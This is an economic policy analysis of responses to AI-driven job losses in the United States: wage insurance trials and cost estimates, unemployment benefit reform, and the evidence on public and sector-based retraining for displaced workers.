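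The results describe workers aged about 50. Only 17% of the approved workers were college graduates, a much smaller share than in the occupations most exposed to AI. The effect did not differ significantly by education, sex, race or local unemployment. But a paralegal or programmer facing a large pay cut might respond differently, especially if the new job paid more than the $50,000 limit.

The study also didn't measure crowding out. A 51-year-old with wage insurance and a 49-year-old without it might lose their jobs at the same plant and apply for the same vacancy. If the subsidy leads the older worker to take the job first, the comparison shows a gain for one and a loss for the other, although the number of jobs hasn't changed. The effect on the wider labour market was probably tiny in this case, since fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible.

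Employers had little chance to exploit the subsidy either, because the state paid workers directly and firms generally didn't know who was receiving it. *Wage Insurance* (2024), the researchers' post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, warns that under a larger scheme employers might offer lower wages, knowing that some applicants will get a top-up. Any proposal to extend wage insurance to AI job losses has to allow for this risk.

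### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two foreign schemes based on the same idea did much less to get people back to work. Their rules differed in several ways.

| | United States (from 2009) | Canada (mid-1990s) | Germany (2003–2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim | Trade-displaced workers aged 50 or over | Displaced workers with at least three years of continuous employment | Unemployed workers aged 50 or over |
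| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% | 75% | 50% of the gap in take-home pay, then 30% in the second year |
| Deadline for finding a job | None, but the two years could start running before then | 26 weeks | At least 120 days of unemployment benefit still unused |
| Application before starting work | Not required | Researchers made the offer in advance | Required |

Canada tested its version of wage insurance, the Earnings Supplement Project, in a randomised trial. Researchers enrolled 8,144 displaced workers and offered the supplement to a random half. It covered three-quarters of the gap between a worker's old and new pay, up to C$250 a week, but only if the worker found a job of at least 30 hours a week within 26 weeks. Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (1999) report the effects in full, and *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010) reviews the results.

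The offer raised the share who found full-time work in that period by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the offer, the group earned 4.6% less on average than the control group. Time on unemployment benefits hardly changed, so the program did not produce the savings that accounted for the American result. The supplement cost the Canadian government a net C$1,340 per person offered it during those 15 months.

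Few people benefited from the Canadian offer because they had to find a job within 26 weeks. About six in ten of those with the offer didn't find one in time, and only two in ten ever received a payment. In the American study, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. The American pilot had the same deadline before 2009 and attracted few people. Take-up rose markedly after Congress removed the deadline, although Congress changed other rules as well.

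Another Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, also had a more generous deadline and better results. It gave people a year to find full-time work, raised employment and earnings, and paid for itself. But its participants were low-income lone parents, who may have responded differently from experienced workers who had lost good jobs.

The 75% subsidy rate is a likelier cause of the fall in earnings than the deadline, because it left workers with only a quarter of any extra pay they got by holding out for a better offer. In focus groups, participants said the supplement hadn't made them search harder but had led them to consider entry-level jobs, a sign that it had lowered their reservation wage (the lowest pay they would accept). The Canadian control group also had ordinary unemployment benefits rather than long courses with income support, so its members had less reason to stay out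 of work than the younger Americans did.

Germany's Entgeltsicherung, or "pay protection", offered a much weaker incentive. *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* (van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan, 2016) gives the example of a single person whose gross pay falls from €4,000 to €3,500 a month. The loss after tax and social contributions is €223 a month, of which the scheme pays €111 in the first year and about €67 in the second. Workers had to apply before starting the new job, so anyone who heard about the scheme too late got nothing. Fewer than 10,000 people had taken part by 2006, although participation grew to almost 20,000 in 2011.

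Van den Berg and colleagues sent a brochure about the scheme to 2,600 randomly selected unemployed men in October 2011 to test whether more information would help. It raised awareness of the scheme by about 20 percentage points. Among men aged 50 to 54, more claimed the subsidy but no more found work, so the researchers concluded that the extra payments all went to men who would have found work anyway. These men were 5 percentage points less likely to start a job by the end of the year, perhaps because they had become choosier. Men aged 55 to 59 were 4 points more likely to have found a job by the end of 2012, while the brochure made no difference to those over 60.

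The German experiment was a poor test of wage insurance itself. The scheme closed to new entrants at the end of 2011, which gave the men only three months to find a job and claim. Men aged 55 to 59 who started work in 2012 couldn't have received the subsidy, although some may not have known it had closed. The researchers also estimated the effect of knowing about the scheme, as opposed to receiving a brochure, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm any effect on employment.

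Hyman and colleagues suggest that German take-up was low because workers had to apply in advance, but that can't be the whole explanation. About two-thirds of the surveyed men who got no brochure already knew about the scheme. Only 6% of all the men in the experiment started any job in the last three months of 2011, and a wage top-up is no use to someone without an offer. Requiring workers to apply in advance does spare taxpayers some deadweight, since a worker who first hears of the subsidy after accepting a job can't have taken the job because of it. The American scheme let such workers claim, and by the study's estimates it still saved the government money.

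## Extending wage insurance to AI job losses, or strengthening unemployment benefits instead

Congress has only ever offered wage insurance to workers who lost their jobs to trade. Several proposals would extend it to people displaced by AI. Robert Litan sets out a costed scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose federal wage insurance as part of a wider programme in *AI Disruption Plan*, for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. Senate Democrats have instead proposed a bill to strengthen unemployment insurance.

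### Insuring displaced workers whatever the cause

Litan has argued since at least 2001 for insuring displaced workers' pay, whatever caused the layoff. *A Prescription to Relieve Worker Anxiety* (Kletzer and Litan, 2001) proposed paying workers half the gap between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 a year, if they had lost a full-time job held for at least two years and found another full-time job. Payments would end two years after the layoff. A worker whose salary fell from $40,000 to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year.

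*A Fairer Deal for America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Litan and Warren, 2005) kept most of these terms but started the two-year period when the worker took a new job or after 26 weeks out of work, whichever came first. Senator Charles Schumer and Representative Jim McDermott put similar terms into a bill in 2007. Brookings' *Strengthening the Nation's Safety Net* estimated that the bill would help 350,000 to 500,000 workers a year, but Congress never passed it.

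Brainard and colleagues doubted that private insurers would ever sell wage insurance, because the people most eager to buy it would be those most likely to lose their jobs. AI would make this problem worse, since an office worker whose employer is testing software that does her job knows more about her risk of being laid off than any insurer does.

Third Way's narrower version would cover people "over a certain age" who have to take lower-paid work because of AI. Its example is a 56-year-old. Horwitz and Moller don't specify the age limit, how much of the wage gap the payments would cover, or how long they would last.

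### A national cost estimate

About 1.1 million Americans a year lose a job they have held for at least three years. If 60% of them find full-time work within a year, and 51% of those earn less than before, as in the latest official survey, about 337,000 people a year would have a pay cut to insure. If half of them lose $8,000 a year, 30% lose $20,000 and 20% lose $50,000, the average loss would be $20,000 a year.

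A scheme that covered half the gap, up to $10,000 a year, would pay these three groups $4,000, $10,000 and $10,000, or $7,000 on average. Over two years, that comes to $14,000 for each of 337,000 people, or about $4.7 billion. This would also be the annual cost once the scheme was fully running, if everyone eligible claimed and nobody's pay recovered during the two years. That is about $29 a year for each of roughly 160 million workers.

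The table changes one or two rules at a time and leaves the other assumptions alone.

| Version of the scheme | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Basic plan: half the gap, up to $10,000 a year, for two years | $4.7 billion |
| Payments last one year | $2.4 billion |
| The two years start at the layoff, and the average search takes six months | $3.5 billion |
| 30% of the gap | $3.4 billion |
| 70% of the gap | $5.3 billion |
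| Cap of $20,000 a year | $6.1 billion |
| 70% of the gap and a cap of $20,000 a year | $7.4 billion |
| Cap of $10,000 in total, as in the trade scheme | $3.0 billion |
| Only people aged 50 or over, if they are a third of claimants | $1.6 billion |

The average loss is the least certain assumption. Kletzer and Litan put it at $7,513 for 1999 (roughly $15,000 in today's money), and Brainard and colleagues at $17,463 for 2001 (roughly $33,000). The cost also depends on the state of the economy. Brainard and colleagues estimated that the basic plan would have cost $2.6 billion in 2000 and $5.1 billion in 2002, when unemployment was higher. If AI doubled displacement to 2.2 million people a year, half of them found full-time work, and 70% of those who did earned less than before, the basic plan would cost about $10.8 billion.

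Brainard and colleagues expected wage insurance to save more than $400 million a year because people would leave unemployment benefits sooner. They based this on the Canadian trial, which they read as having cut time out of work by 4.4%. The trial actually raised the share of people finding full-time work by 4.4 percentage points, and it produced no such savings. The later American study, in which wage insurance paid for itself, is better evidence for savings, though its workers could draw benefits for an unusually long time.

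### Choosing the rules

The share of the wage gap that the insurance replaces and the cap on payments have to be set together. Under a $10,000 cap, raising the share from 50% to 70% adds only about 11% to the cost, and all the extra money goes to people with small losses, because everyone else has already reached the cap. A higher cap helps people who move from well-paid jobs to ones that pay much less. For example, someone whose pay drops from $120,000 to $70,000 would get $10,000 a year under the basic plan, a fifth of the loss.

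LaLonde (2007), in *The Case for Wage Insurance*, objected that plans with low caps, two-year limits and earnings ceilings fail many of the middle-aged, middle-class workers who lose most. The same problem would arise with AI, because the most exposed workers tend to be better paid. Some past white-collar losses were small, however. Brainard and colleagues found that people displaced from computer systems design between 2001 and 2003 had earned $65,921 on average and took a pay cut of only 6%, compared with 20% in manufacturing. Those workers could still sell their skills elsewhere, but workers displaced by AI may not be able to.

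An age limit saves a lot of money, and the best American evidence comes from workers aged about 50. Brainard and colleagues nevertheless opposed one. They thought wage insurance would suit mid-career workers whose general skills were still valuable but whose specialised skills no longer were. That description fits a 42-year-old claims adjuster as well as a 52-year-old one.

The tenure rule excludes even more people. In Kletzer and Litan's figures for 1999, 1.5 million of the 3.6 million displaced workers who had found new full-time jobs had spent less than two years in their old ones. If they had taken pay cuts as often as longer-serving workers, dropping the rule would have added about 460,000 people to the 651,000 who qualified. Some tenure rule is sensible, because it directs money to people with more job-specific skill to lose and discourages repeat claims. Litan's 2015 essay *Wage insurance*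 sets the requirement at one year.

Starting the two years at the layoff cuts the cost in the table by about a quarter and rewards a quick return to work. It also penalises people who take a long time to find work through no fault of their own. The worker whose pay drops from $40,000 to $30,000 would collect $10,000 if she found the new job at once, but only $6,250 if it took her nine months.

Requiring proof that AI caused a layoff could save the most money. If officials attributed one layoff in ten to AI, the basic plan would cost less than $500 million a year. Third Way's wording implies a test of this kind, though trade assistance showed that such tests can exclude many deserving people. Brainard and colleagues argued that the cause should not matter, since a worker replaced by software loses as much as one replaced by imports, and the jobs easiest to send abroad are often the easiest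 to automate. They also pointed to the trade assistance program's wage insurance pilot, which enrolled about 288 people in 2003. Applicants had to lack easily transferable skills and still find a job within 26 weeks.

To pay for wage insurance, Brainard and colleagues would have raised the federal unemployment tax, which then cost employers 0.8% of the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, or $56. Third Way would tax capital gains and dividends more like wages and estimates that this would raise roughly $40 billion a year. That is more than eight times the cost of the basic plan, but the money would also have to cover better unemployment benefits and training.

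### The unemployment insurance bill

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026. Schumer, who sponsored the 2007 wage insurance bill, is a co-sponsor. Wyden's bill would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. A separate "jobseeker's allowance" would go to people who remain uncovered, such as gig workers. When unemployment reaches 8.5%, benefits could last 52 weeks, double the usual maximum, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

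The bill's "Transition Wages" provision, which deals with AI more directly, would give people displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Officials would again have to decide what caused a layoff, but a worker wrongly denied would lose only the additional weeks. The bill is unlikely to pass because Democrats don't control the Senate.

The case for minimum standards is strong even without AI. Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, according to *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* in The New York Times. The maximum total is $3,300, compared with $11,700 in California. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (2026) reports that Massachusetts pays for up to 30 weeks. It also reports that almost three-quarters of the unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits in 2022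 never applied, some because they didn't understand the rules and others because the application was complicated.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) calls for larger and longer unemployment benefits, with broader eligibility rules that are the same in every state. It also proposes changing employers' incentives, because in most states a firm's tax rate rises when its former staff claim benefits, which gives it a reason to contest their claims. The institute, which is close to the labour movement, is wary of a separate programme for AI job losses because it would be hard to define who qualifies and Congress might fail to renew it, as happened with Trade Adjustment Assistance.

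Equitable Growth supports similar reforms but argues that they would not be enough. Congress designed unemployment insurance to support people through a slump until employers started hiring again. If AI displaces people with similar skills in several industries at once, they will compete for the same vacancies and may need to change occupation. A benefit that lasts six months gives them little time to do so.

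The full 52 weeks of benefits would require an unemployment rate of 8.5%. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and in a labour force of roughly 170 million, reaching 8.5% would take about 7.7 million more unemployed people. If an occupation of two million people disappeared overnight, the rate would rise by only about 1.2 percentage points. Those two million would badly need more time, but their job losses alone would not trigger the full 52 weeks.

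Longer benefits also don't cover health insurance, a large cost of losing a job in the United States. The economist Edwards (2026) considers it the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. People who keep their former employer's plan have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. Kletzer and Litan proposed subsidising premiums for up to six months after a layoff. They estimated the cost of a 50% subsidy at $742 million in 1999, about a third of the cost of their capped wage insurance.

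### Which losses each approach covers

Suppose two people lose $60,000 jobs in a state that pays unemployment benefits of $500 a week for 26 weeks. One finds a job at $45,000 after four months. The basic wage insurance plan pays her $7,500 a year, or $15,000 in total, while a longer unemployment benefit would give her nothing extra. The other is still looking for work a year later. Wage insurance has paid him nothing, whereas a 52-week unemployment benefit would have paid him another $13,000.

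Wage insurance therefore helps least when jobs are scarce. In Brainard and colleagues' figures, the number of workers displaced from full-time jobs they had held for at least two years rose from 1.99 million in 2001 to 2.32 million in 2003, but the number who would have qualified for wage insurance fell from 514,000 to 375,000 because fewer had found full-time work. Litan acknowledged in 2015 that recessions make the policy less effective, but argued that it would still help because firms have vacancies even in a slump, and workers whose pay was topped up by the insurance could accept lower wages in return for training.

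That argument is hard to reconcile with his answer to the fear that a large scheme would lead employers to offer lower wages. Kletzer and Litan replied that the effect would be small, because most applicants for a typical job would have no subsidy. But if wage insurance doesn't lower what employers pay, it can't subsidise the training they provide either.

Critics usually object that longer unemployment benefits slow the return to work. Solon and Gramm go further and warn that a larger safety net could idle millions of workers. Equitable Growth cites a study of California from 2000 to 2020 that found little such harm. California caps its benefit at $450 a week, however, so the study is weaker evidence about the larger payments that reformers want. A longer search can also lead to a better job. After North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, workers ended up in worse-matched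 jobs at lower wages.

The two policies would work better together than alone. Wage insurance gives someone on a 52-week benefit a reason to take a job in the fourth month, and the government saves more if that person would otherwise have claimed for the full year. Third Way proposes both. So does The Hamilton Project's older *Reforming Unemployment Insurance for the Twenty First Century Workforce*, which would finance larger unemployment benefits by applying the federal tax to the first $45,000 of wages.

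### If AI cuts pay across a whole occupation

Suppose AI lowers the going rate for translators from $70,000 to $50,000 a year. A translator who loses her job gains little from searching longer for the same work, because nobody pays $70,000 any more. Extra weeks of unemployment benefits help only if she uses them to prepare for a different occupation. Wage insurance would at least pay her $10,000 a year for two years. But if the $20,000 gap lasts for 15 years, her loss is about $218,000, discounted at 5% a year, and the payments cover only 9% of it.

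Translators who keep their jobs at the lower rate would get nothing from either policy. One who accepts a cut to $50,000 would earn $10,000 less than a colleague who is laid off, finds the same work elsewhere for $50,000 and receives the top-up, so some people would be better off if their employer dismissed them. And since most experienced applicants in the occupation would have the subsidy, Kletzer and Litan's answer about employers would no longer hold. Firms could offer less, because each $1,000 cut from a worker's pay would reduce that worker's income by only $500 until the payments reached the cap.

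There is also little evidence that wage insurance would move people out of a shrinking occupation. Brainard and colleagues expected it to broaden workers' job searches, but the American trade scheme had no effect on how many workers changed industry. The automation of telephone exchanges offers some support for protecting existing workers. According to The Argument, it hurt the operators already employed but not later cohorts of young workers.

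## Public retraining in the United States and workers exposed to AI

The United States retrains workers for new occupations mainly through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced the similar Workforce Investment Act (WIA) in 2014. Unlike Trade Adjustment Assistance, WIOA covers displaced workers regardless of why they were laid off.

### What a displaced worker can get

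A laid-off office clerk would start at an American Job Center, one of the public offices that deliver the Act's services. Any adult can use the basic services, such as job listings. To join the stream for dislocated workers, she must be unlikely to return to her old occupation or industry, or have lost her job in a closure or mass layoff. A counsellor then assesses her skills, goes through local vacancies with her and helps with her search.

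If they decide that she needs training, she may get a voucher for a course from a state-approved list. Choosing a good course is hard. Jacobs, an AI policy researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that the Act funds about 75,000 courses from 7,000 providers, and that there is little comparable information on the courses' results.

States and local boards set the voucher's value, which is usually small. In the funding stream that gives priority to low-income adults, spending averages about $2,400 per person trained, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Average college fees in Ohio were already $6,400 a year in 2010. The voucher covers only what other sources, such as federal Pell grants for students, don't pay. Under WIA, a typical course began about three months after a person qualified for help and lasted about five months.

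Funding for retraining is small relative to the number of workers who lose their jobs. States receive about $1 billion a year for dislocated workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dislocated Worker Activities in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)*. That is roughly $900 for each of the 1.1 million long-tenured workers who lose their jobs in a typical year. About 220,000 people, not only dislocated workers, received training vouchers in 2019, according to Open Campus' *A call to move beyond vouchers for workforce training* (2023).

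### Higher pay for trainees from exposed jobs

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on AI-exposed workers in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* They began with more than 1.6 million training spells from 2012 to 2023, each covering one person's time in the programme, but could use only 108,215 because most records lacked an occupation code or other details. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the largest groups from the most exposed occupations.

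The researchers matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help. Both came from the same broad occupational group, had similarly exposed jobs and left the programme in the same year, and they were as alike as possible in age, education, location and other characteristics. In the three quarters after leaving, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned $1,466 a quarter more than their matches, or about 13% of their previous earnings. Trainees from less exposed occupations earned $1,945 a quarter more than theirs. These figures are in 2010 dollars and would be roughly 50% higher in today's dollars.

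People who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained $1,039 a quarter, which Hyman and colleagues call a 29% penalty relative to the $1,466 average for everyone from a highly exposed job. A closer comparison is with people who trained for less exposed occupations, who gained $2,272, making the penalty 54%. But people chose their own courses, and those aiming for AI-intensive work had earned more to begin with, so they may have had less room for improvement.

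The latest version of the paper adds data for 2024 and focuses more on how returns changed over time. For workers from highly exposed jobs, the gain from retraining rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The paper attributes most of this rise to moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses that teach skills complementary to AI. An earlier revision estimated a rise from $900 to $2,900.

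The August 2025 version had emphasised the labour market instead. Employers badly needed staff in the early 2020s, and a certificate may have helped them choose among applicants they would normally have turned away. Both explanations could be right, since changing occupation is easier when employers are short of staff. But if the labour market explains much of the result, someone finishing a course in late 2026, with payrolls shrinking, can't count on $3,000 a quarter.

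The August estimates also leave out any earnings that workers lose during training, because the earnings comparison begins only after they leave the programme. Trainees from exposed jobs spent about five quarters in the programme, compared with about three for their matches. The matching was also imperfect. About 30% of the trainees from exposed jobs were employed when they enrolled, compared with 20% of their matches, which suggests that the exposed group started in a stronger position.

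### Little movement into less routine work

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in May, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the same programme. It covers more than 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023, but only about 5% involve training. Most of the rest are for people who got lighter help, such as job matching or career advice.

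Jacobs and Canedy ask whether people moved into work that is harder to automate. They measure this by how routine an occupation's tasks are, both mental (such as data entry) and manual (such as repetitive assembly). They combine this measure with pay in an index that runs from −1 to 1:

index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

A score above zero counts as success. By this standard, 61% of trainees succeeded, only slightly more than the 58% among participants who had no training. About three-quarters of trainees earned more than before, but far fewer moved into less routine work. On average, the trainees' new jobs involved slightly more routine manual work, probably in large part because 16% of trainees became truck drivers, their most common new occupation. The paper's text describes this shift toward routine manual work as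 an improvement, but in its formula the shift lowers the score.

Among all participants with adequate data, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry, so the finding that people tend to return to their old field needs qualification. Most people changed occupation, but usually to one with a similar amount of routine work. Few people in the programme retrain, so these figures don't show that retraining failed to move people into new fields. Also, only about 1.2% of the records have an occupation code for both the old job and the new one.

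Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the rise in trainees' pay would have happened without the training, because people often enrol after a temporary drop in earnings. A clerk who normally earns $11,000 a quarter might earn $6,000 in the quarter before she enrols and $9,000 after the course. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of $3,000, even if she would have recovered just as much without the course.

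### How two studies of one programme can disagree

Earnings can recover without training, which is a serious problem for a before-and-after comparison but less of one for Hyman and colleagues' study, which compares trainees with matched workers. The two groups had almost the same earnings in each of the three quarters before the trainees enrolled, so an ordinary rebound should have raised earnings in both. Recovery could still explain part of the gap between them if trainees were more determined to find work or already had a job in mind.

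The studies also define success differently. If a customer service representative becomes a truck driver and earns more, Hyman and colleagues count both the higher pay and the move to an occupation less exposed to AI. On the routine-work index, the higher pay counts in her favour, but the routine manual work counts against her. Jacobs and Canedy chose this index partly because AI had displaced few workers before 2023, so their study tests how well the programme protected people from earlier kinds of automation.

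Jacobs and Canedy also matched 64,527 trainees with similar participants who hadn't trained. Training lowered the index by 0.009, which is close to zero. This need not contradict the large pay gains in the other study, because a moderate pay rise barely changes the index. The index measures pay on a roughly logarithmic scale from the lowest earners to the highest. If those extremes were $100 and $35,000 a quarter, a 13% rise would add only about 0.01 to the index, and a small shift towards routine work could cancel it out.

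Both findings could be true, since training may have raised people's pay for a while without making their jobs much safer from automation. Neither study can establish how much training raised pay, because people and their counsellors decided who would train.

### A randomised trial of the earlier programme

The strongest test of public retraining is a randomised trial of WIA, reported in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017). Between November 2011 and April 2013, staff in 28 randomly chosen areas enrolled more than 35,000 people. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first could get all the programme's services, including training. The second could get counselling and other staff help but no WIA training money for 15 months. The third could get only the basic services open to everyone.

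Access to training money didn't raise earnings over the next 30 months. People who could get it at first earned somewhat less than those offered only staff help, because more of them were studying, but they later caught up. Mathematica found that training funded by the programme was a net cost to both participants and taxpayers over that period.

But the trial tested access to training money, not training itself. Half of the group with access enrolled in a course, and so did 41% of the group without it, using other grants or their own savings. Access therefore led only 9 in 100 people to train who would not have done so otherwise. If training raised each of those people's earnings by $1,466 a quarter, the average difference between the groups would be $132. The trial could easily have missed an effect that small, and Mathematica itself calls the evidence on training inconclusive.

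The trial gives reasons to expect modest results. About one in five trainees left a course before finishing it. Of those who trained for a specific occupation, only about two in five found a job in it. Unemployment was also near 8% in 2012, and funding was at its lowest in more than a decade.

Staff help did better. According to employers' payroll reports, people offered it earned $3,300 more over three years than those limited to basic services. In a survey, the gain was $7,100 over 30 months. The higher figure is hard to believe, because the group offered training as well as staff help gained only about $3,400 in the same survey. Even $3,300 is a lot for help that included, on average, 27 extra minutes of one-to-one advice. Staff may have helped partly by steering people towards better courses, since those who had their help were more likely to earn a credential.

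### Unemployed adults at community college

Most unemployed people who go back to study don't use the federal programme. In Ohio, nearly 88,000 workers enrolled in public colleges and technical centres after a layoff, while 27,000 retrained through the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). In *Further Education During Unemployment*, Leung and Pei (2023) studied people who claimed unemployment benefits between 2004 and 2011 and enrolled at a community college or technical centre within two years. They matched these students with similar claimants who didn't enrol.

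Enrolling lowered people's earnings for the first two years. In the third and fourth years, they earned about 6% more than their matches, or $348 a quarter. The gain came mainly from higher employment and was concentrated among people who changed industry, especially those who went into health care. Among the earliest students, whom Leung and Pei could follow for longer, the gain reached 13% after ten years.

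This long follow-up matters because the Ohio students were only beginning to benefit after three years, which is as long as the WIA trial ran. The only earlier study, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, followed long-serving workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s. It found gains of 6 to 8% from enrolling, though the results depended heavily on the statistical model. Neither study assigned workers to training at random, but their agreement across two states and two decades makes a gain of about 6% more credible than either would alone.

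The timing of a course also seems to matter. A 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations by Card, Kluve and Weber found signs that employment programmes work better in weak labour markets, whereas Hyman and colleagues found the largest returns when labour was scarce. The Ohio results suggest how both findings could be true. Gains were larger for people who enrolled during the Great Recession, when studying meant giving up little pay because jobs were few, and who looked for work as hiring recovered. Governments could expand training early in a slump, although workers can't plan for this timing themselves.

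### Which occupations to retrain for

The evidence favours moving into less exposed work over learning to compete in the most exposed jobs. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, cautiously gives this advice in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*. She warns that the workers studied mostly had lower incomes, so the results may not apply to others.

A more hopeful result from the August 2025 paper is that 25 to 40% of occupations are "AI-retrainable", meaning that trainees from those occupations, on average, did better on pay than their matches and moved into jobs that were at least as AI-intensive as their matches' jobs. The new jobs didn't have to be more AI-intensive than the trainees' previous ones. Among occupations initially highly exposed to AI, the share was only 21 to 23%.

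Prospects also differ greatly by workers' previous occupation. The paper ranks 23 broad occupational groups by how well their workers moved into better-paid, more AI-intensive jobs. Legal work came first, while office and administrative support came 22nd. But even legal workers' gains may not last, since paralegals often became insurance claims clerks, a job that machines could also take over. Customer service representatives tended to become truck drivers or movers.

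An occupation with low exposure to AI isn't necessarily a good choice. Jacobs cites research by the economist David Deming and colleagues that found about 40% of the programme's trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs. The most common of these, such as nursing assistant, pay less than $25,000 a year. Registered and practical nursing pay better and together made up about 10% of the jobs trainees went into, but earning a nursing licence takes longer than most short courses last.

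Some workers may do better to stay in their occupation and learn its new tools. Rachel Lipson, a workforce researcher who helped write a critique of the voucher system, calls such occupations "retooled" jobs in the National Academies' *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI*. The job title stays the same while the skills change, so she expects much of the training to happen at work. Workplace training is little help to workers who have already been laid off. For them, a sensible course leads to a recognised licence in an occupation where local employers are hiring at a wage they could live on.

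### What a 50-year-old clerk could expect

About 6.1 million Americans work in occupations, mainly clerical and administrative, that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers are poorly placed to adapt (Manning and Aguirre, 2026, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*). That is about 28 times the number of people who got a training voucher in 2019.

Suppose a 50-year-old clerk loses a job that paid $44,000 a year and could soon find another at $36,000. If she goes to a job centre straight away and follows the typical WIA timetable, her course begins after three months and ends after eight, but in most states her unemployment benefits run out after six months. A voucher of about $2,400 might cover the fees for a short course, but not her living costs. She would also lose $15,000 in pay by studying full time for five months instead of working in the $36,000 job.

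The table applies each estimate to her case. It treats the gains as if they were in today's dollars and assumes that they last.

| Source of the estimate | Extra pay per year | Months of work to recover $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman and colleagues, latest version, 2022–2024 | $12,000 | 15 |
| Hyman and colleagues, August 2025 version | $5,900 | 31 |
| Leung and Pei, third and fourth years | $2,200 | 82 |
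| Mathematica, access to WIA training money | None found | Never |

The lower rows are probably the better guide for someone her age. In the August 2025 study, trainees from exposed jobs were about 40 on average. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of all participants with a successful outcome fell from 59% at ages 35 to 39 to 53% at 50 to 54, and to 47% at 60 to 64. Those figures leave out people who found no job afterwards, so the true decline with age may be steeper. The older participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance, who mostly took longer courses, were still behind after four years.

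At the Ohio rate of return, the course wouldn't pay for itself until the clerk was about 57. If she couldn't have found work during those five months, the course would cost her little and could pay off much sooner. Counselling is less risky in either case, because she can use it while she looks for work. If she gained as much as the average person in the trial, she would earn about $3,300 more over three years.

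## Training designed with employers in one industry

Sector-based training is designed with employers in one industry. By contrast, a worker with a federal training voucher chooses a course and hopes that someone will be hiring when it ends. A few sector-based programmes have produced some of the largest earnings gains in American training trials, but mainly for people who were young or low-paid.

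### How the programmes work

The provider, usually a non-profit, first looks for an industry in which local firms need staff, pay well from the start and offer promotion. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) identifies health care, manufacturing and information technology (IT) as the usual choices. Per Scholas, a non-profit in the Bronx, chose IT. It taught computer repair in the early 2000s and later added other IT skills as employers' needs changed.

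To screen applicants, Per Scholas required a high-school diploma and, in its first trial, at least a tenth-grade level in English and maths. Compulsory interviews and information sessions helped weed out people who weren't committed. Staff also turned down applicants who could easily have found a job without the programme, according to the *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that paid for some of the research.

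The Per Scholas course lasts 15 weeks and prepares people for certificates such as the A+, which shows employers that the holder can fix computers and trace network faults. Employers help shape the curriculum, and trainees practise for interviews. Staff then introduce graduates to firms they know and vouch for them. After graduates start work, staff keep in touch, advise them on promotion and help them look for a new job if theirs ends.

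### What the trials found

WorkAdvance tested this model with four providers. Between June 2011 and June 2013, the research organisation MDRC assigned 2,564 applicants by lottery to the programme or to a control group, whose members could use any other training in the area. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through full-time college courses in nursing and other health-care occupations. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes in IT or finance, followed by a six-month internship.

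The table shows how much the offer of a training place raised yearly earnings. An asterisk marks an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

| Programme | Industry | People in the trial | Average age | Gain in years 2–3 | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (WorkAdvance) | IT | 690 | 31 | 31% | 5%* in year 10 |
| Towards Employment (WorkAdvance) | Health care, manufacturing | 698 | 35 | 12%* | 5%* in year 7 |
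| Madison Strategies (WorkAdvance) | Transport, manufacturing | 697 | 35 | 6%* | 2%* in year 7 |
| St. Nicks Alliance (WorkAdvance) | Environmental clean-up, pest control | 479 | 35 | −1%* | 10%* in year 7 |
| Project QUEST | Health care | 410 | 30 | No clear gain | 15–20% in years 9–14* |
| Year Up | IT, finance | 2,544 | 18 to 24 (range) | About 40% | 30% in year 7 |

Per Scholas was the only WorkAdvance provider with long experience of this kind of training, and it did far better than the other three. Over ten years, people offered a place in its programme earned about $42,000 (16%) more in total than the control group. The programme cost about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars.

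However, the yearly gain fell from 15% in year 8 to 6% in year 9 and 5% in year 10. Arnold Ventures points out that this could be chance, because people's earnings spread out over time, which makes an effect harder to detect. But the control group seems to have been catching up. Its average earnings rose by 20% between years 8 and 10, compared with 9% for the Per Scholas group. Staff shortages after the pandemic may have helped people without a certificate to get better jobs.

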